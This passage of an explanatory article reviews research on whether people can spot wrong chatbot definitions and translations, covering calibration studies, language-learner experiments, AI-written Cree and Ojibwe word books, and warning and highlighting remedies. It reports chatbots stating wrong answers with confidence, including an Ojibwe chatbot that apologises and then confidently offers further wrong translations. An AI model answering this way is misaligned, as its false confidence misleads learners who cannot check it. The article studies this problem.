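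To judge a definition, a reader has to know the word's meaning already or look it up. The same is true of the geography question that asked for the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto. Anagrams are easy to check because the reader can compare the answer with the question and see, for example, that "quoting" uses the same letters as "ngiotuq".

The volunteers could tell which questions were hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them. A reader who realises that a word is rare may therefore be no more careful with a chatbot's definition of it.

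None of the five tasks asked for a definition, and all the models are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar errors from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the errors are. The trend away from declining to answer was not inevitable, since current models differ widely in how often they guess.

### What readers can tell from the wording

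Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some had multiple-choice questions, at levels from high school to professional exams, and others had trivia questions, which the researchers told them not to look up.

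In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the explanations that the models normally give. The researchers compared these participants' estimates with the models' confidence, computed from token probabilities that users don't usually see. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
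|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. They may overestimate by a different amount in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

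The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths that opened with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". They trusted answers more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of certainty. Long usage notes would probably make a wrong definition more convincing too.

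People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not measurably better at judging the answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent.

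However, participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) were more confident in their own answers than in the model's (4.21 versus 3.41 on a five-point scale). That scepticism about the model protects people who have an answer of their own, but someone looking up an unknown word usually doesn't have one.

### Language learners with a chatbot or a dictionary

The experiments so far used general questions. *The effectiveness of ChatGPT as a lexical tool for English* (Lew, Ptasznik and Wolfer, 2024) tested vocabulary with 166 Polish university students of English. Each student used one of three tools, assigned at random: the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5; the English-Polish dictionary Diki; or the *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*, which explains English words in English.

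The test used 40 uncommon phrasal verbs, which are combinations such as "put up with". For half of the verbs, students read an English sentence and translated the underlined part into Polish. For the other half, they translated a Polish sentence into English using a given verb and had to supply the missing particle ("up with" in this example). The researchers also scored whether the students' English sentences conveyed the right meaning, even if they didn't use the intended phrasal verb.

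| Tool | Understood the phrasal verb | Produced the phrasal verb | Conveyed the meaning in English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 71.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |
| Diki | 84.6% | 67.0% | 81.1% |
| Longman | 67.4% | 40.0% | 68.9% |

ChatGPT was clearly the best tool for writing English. GPT-4 gave the marks in the last column and might have favoured text written with a related model's help, but it agreed with each of two human judges on 82% of a sample. ChatGPT's lead is also too large for small marking errors to explain.

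The test of understanding is closer to asking what a word means. On it, students using ChatGPT did worse than those using Diki and slightly better than those using Longman, but both gaps could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for differences between students and between verbs.

The students with ChatGPT misunderstood 29% of the phrasal verbs, but some of the mistakes were probably their own, since students with dictionaries also made many. With ChatGPT, students understood eight of the 20 verbs almost perfectly, while results for the other twelve varied widely and were very low for some. With Diki, they did badly on only two. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong meaning, most of a class can learn it.

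Lew and colleagues found quite a few mistranslations in the ChatGPT group's answers, though they don't say how many. They got the same ones when they asked the chatbot themselves, even with GPT-4. The learners in this group were advanced, had a full sentence for each verb and could question the chatbot however they liked, but they still wrote down its mistakes. The researchers attribute the mistakes to ChatGPT's weaker Polish, which has probably improved in newer models.

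Another comparison, *A Comparative Study on the Effectiveness of AI Chatbots and Dictionary Apps*, favoured the chatbot. In it, 66 Chinese students of English used either the chatbot Kimi or a bilingual dictionary app. Kimi's users understood significantly more of the vocabulary and were better at producing common word combinations. In a surprise test a week later, they also remembered more about how to use the words. Their results varied less from word to word than the app users' did, the opposite of the pattern in Poland.

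A chatbot can therefore be a better tool than a dictionary for many learners, even if it sometimes misleads them. *Perceptions of Chinese dictionary users in the era of GenAI* draws on reviews and questionnaires from over a thousand advanced learners of English, most of whom no longer found dictionaries sufficient for many real tasks. But users' satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence that it is accurate. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car preferred searching with a language model, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

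### Word books for Cree and Ojibwe

Learners of many Indigenous languages have far fewer resources than English learners, who can choose from several good dictionaries. Some have bought books of false vocabulary that were probably written by AI. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* describes *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, which Amazon sold under the author name Thomas Bear. APTN, a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster, found no trace of a Cree expert with that name.

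Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, read a sample of the book and noticed within seconds that something was wrong. The book translated "nikan" as "all", but Lewis said it means "in the front". He didn't recognise other entries, such as "kostaw", as words. He also said that Cree doesn't really have adjectives, which undermines the book's premise.

Nobody has confirmed how the book was made. Three AI detectors classified its introduction as entirely machine-written, but these tools make mistakes. Amazon removed the book and several others after APTN asked about them, though similar titles stayed on sale.

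Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought a similar book of Ojibwe verbs. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, Becking quotes her as saying that it looked like a great resource at first glance but was "riddled with inaccurate translations". She worried that learners would be hurt and discouraged when they tried to use what they had learned, and would then have to unlearn it. Smithsonian Magazine cites a December 2024 newspaper report that AI-generated books for learning Abenaki included words that aren't Abenaki.

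Chatbots can mislead the same learners directly. *Ojibwe Chat*, a record from a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes a public chatbot of that name. A participant had found it while looking for more resources after watching Ojibwe video lessons. Asked to translate "I know him", the chatbot answered "Niminwendaan". When told this was wrong, it apologised and just as confidently offered two more wrong answers, "Nindinaan" or "Nindinawem". Someone at the workshop could recognise the errors, but a learner at home would not have known to object to the first answer and might have taken the apology as a sign that the second was reliable.

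### Warnings and expressed doubt

The simplest remedy is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such notices weak and mixed. In one experiment, such a notice didn't change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. This isn't surprising, because readers can't tell which answer to doubt when the same notice appears with every one.

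Wording that reflects the model's confidence in each answer works better. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using answers already collected, so nobody used a chatbot that always hedged appropriately.

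Doubting the model didn't improve the participants' own answers to the questions, because they still didn't know what the right answers were. Doubt would be more useful to someone asking about a word if it led them to check a dictionary, but the experiment didn't test that.

The usefulness of a warning also depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC, a measure of this separation, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

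Suppose a chatbot with those figures defined 100 words and added a warning to the doubtful definitions instead of withholding them:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No warning | 37 | 2 |
| Warning | 38 | 23 |

The warnings would cover nearly all the wrong definitions, but most of the definitions with a warning would be right. Readers who checked a few of these definitions and found nothing wrong might start to ignore the warnings. When a contract redefines a common word, the model's confidence is almost no guide to whether its definition is right.

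### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested more specific warnings with a newer model, GPT-5. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents with the help of GPT-5's answers, some of which contained deliberately inserted errors. They could open the documents to check the answers. GPT-5 also marked sentences in the answers that seemed to contradict the documents or lack support in them.

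| What participants saw | Quiz answers right |
|---|---:|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours and short explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting clearly helped, but the differences between the three kinds could be due to chance. Participants tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful, although it didn't improve their scores further. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers deliberately switched the labels, and accuracy was lower.

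In the main experiment, GPT-5 highlighted all 104 flawed sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, because it could compare each sentence with the documents. A chatbot defining a word from memory has nothing to compare its answer with. The models that judged software definitions without a source mostly rejected true ones, and highlights that poor could do more harm than good. A chatbot would probably need the dictionary entry to highlight errors as well as GPT-5 did, and it could then simply show the reader that entry.

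### Dictionary links and examples of use

Experiments with other kinds of questions suggest that a link to the entry would help. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, probably because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. In another experiment, however, measures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

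None of this research tested links to dictionary entries. If such links work like other sources, the choice of dictionary will matter. The Polish students understood more with a bilingual dictionary than with one of the best English-only ones, so a learner may be better off with an entry in their own language. A link won't help with words that ordinary dictionaries leave out or with terms that a contract redefines.

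Quoted examples of a word in use could plausibly help readers notice a wrong definition, but none of these experiments tested their effect separately. The examples would have to come from real texts, not from the model, and even then they may not be enough. The Polish students saw a genuine English sentence for almost every phrasal verb they had to understand, and some still accepted ChatGPT's mistranslations.

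Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues report an experiment with three kinds of task, in which this information helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. For vocabulary, a chatbot could show a notice only when someone asks about a dialect word, recent slang or a capitalised term in a contract. The notice wouldn't depend on the model's confidence in its definition, so it would still appear when the model was confidently wrong.
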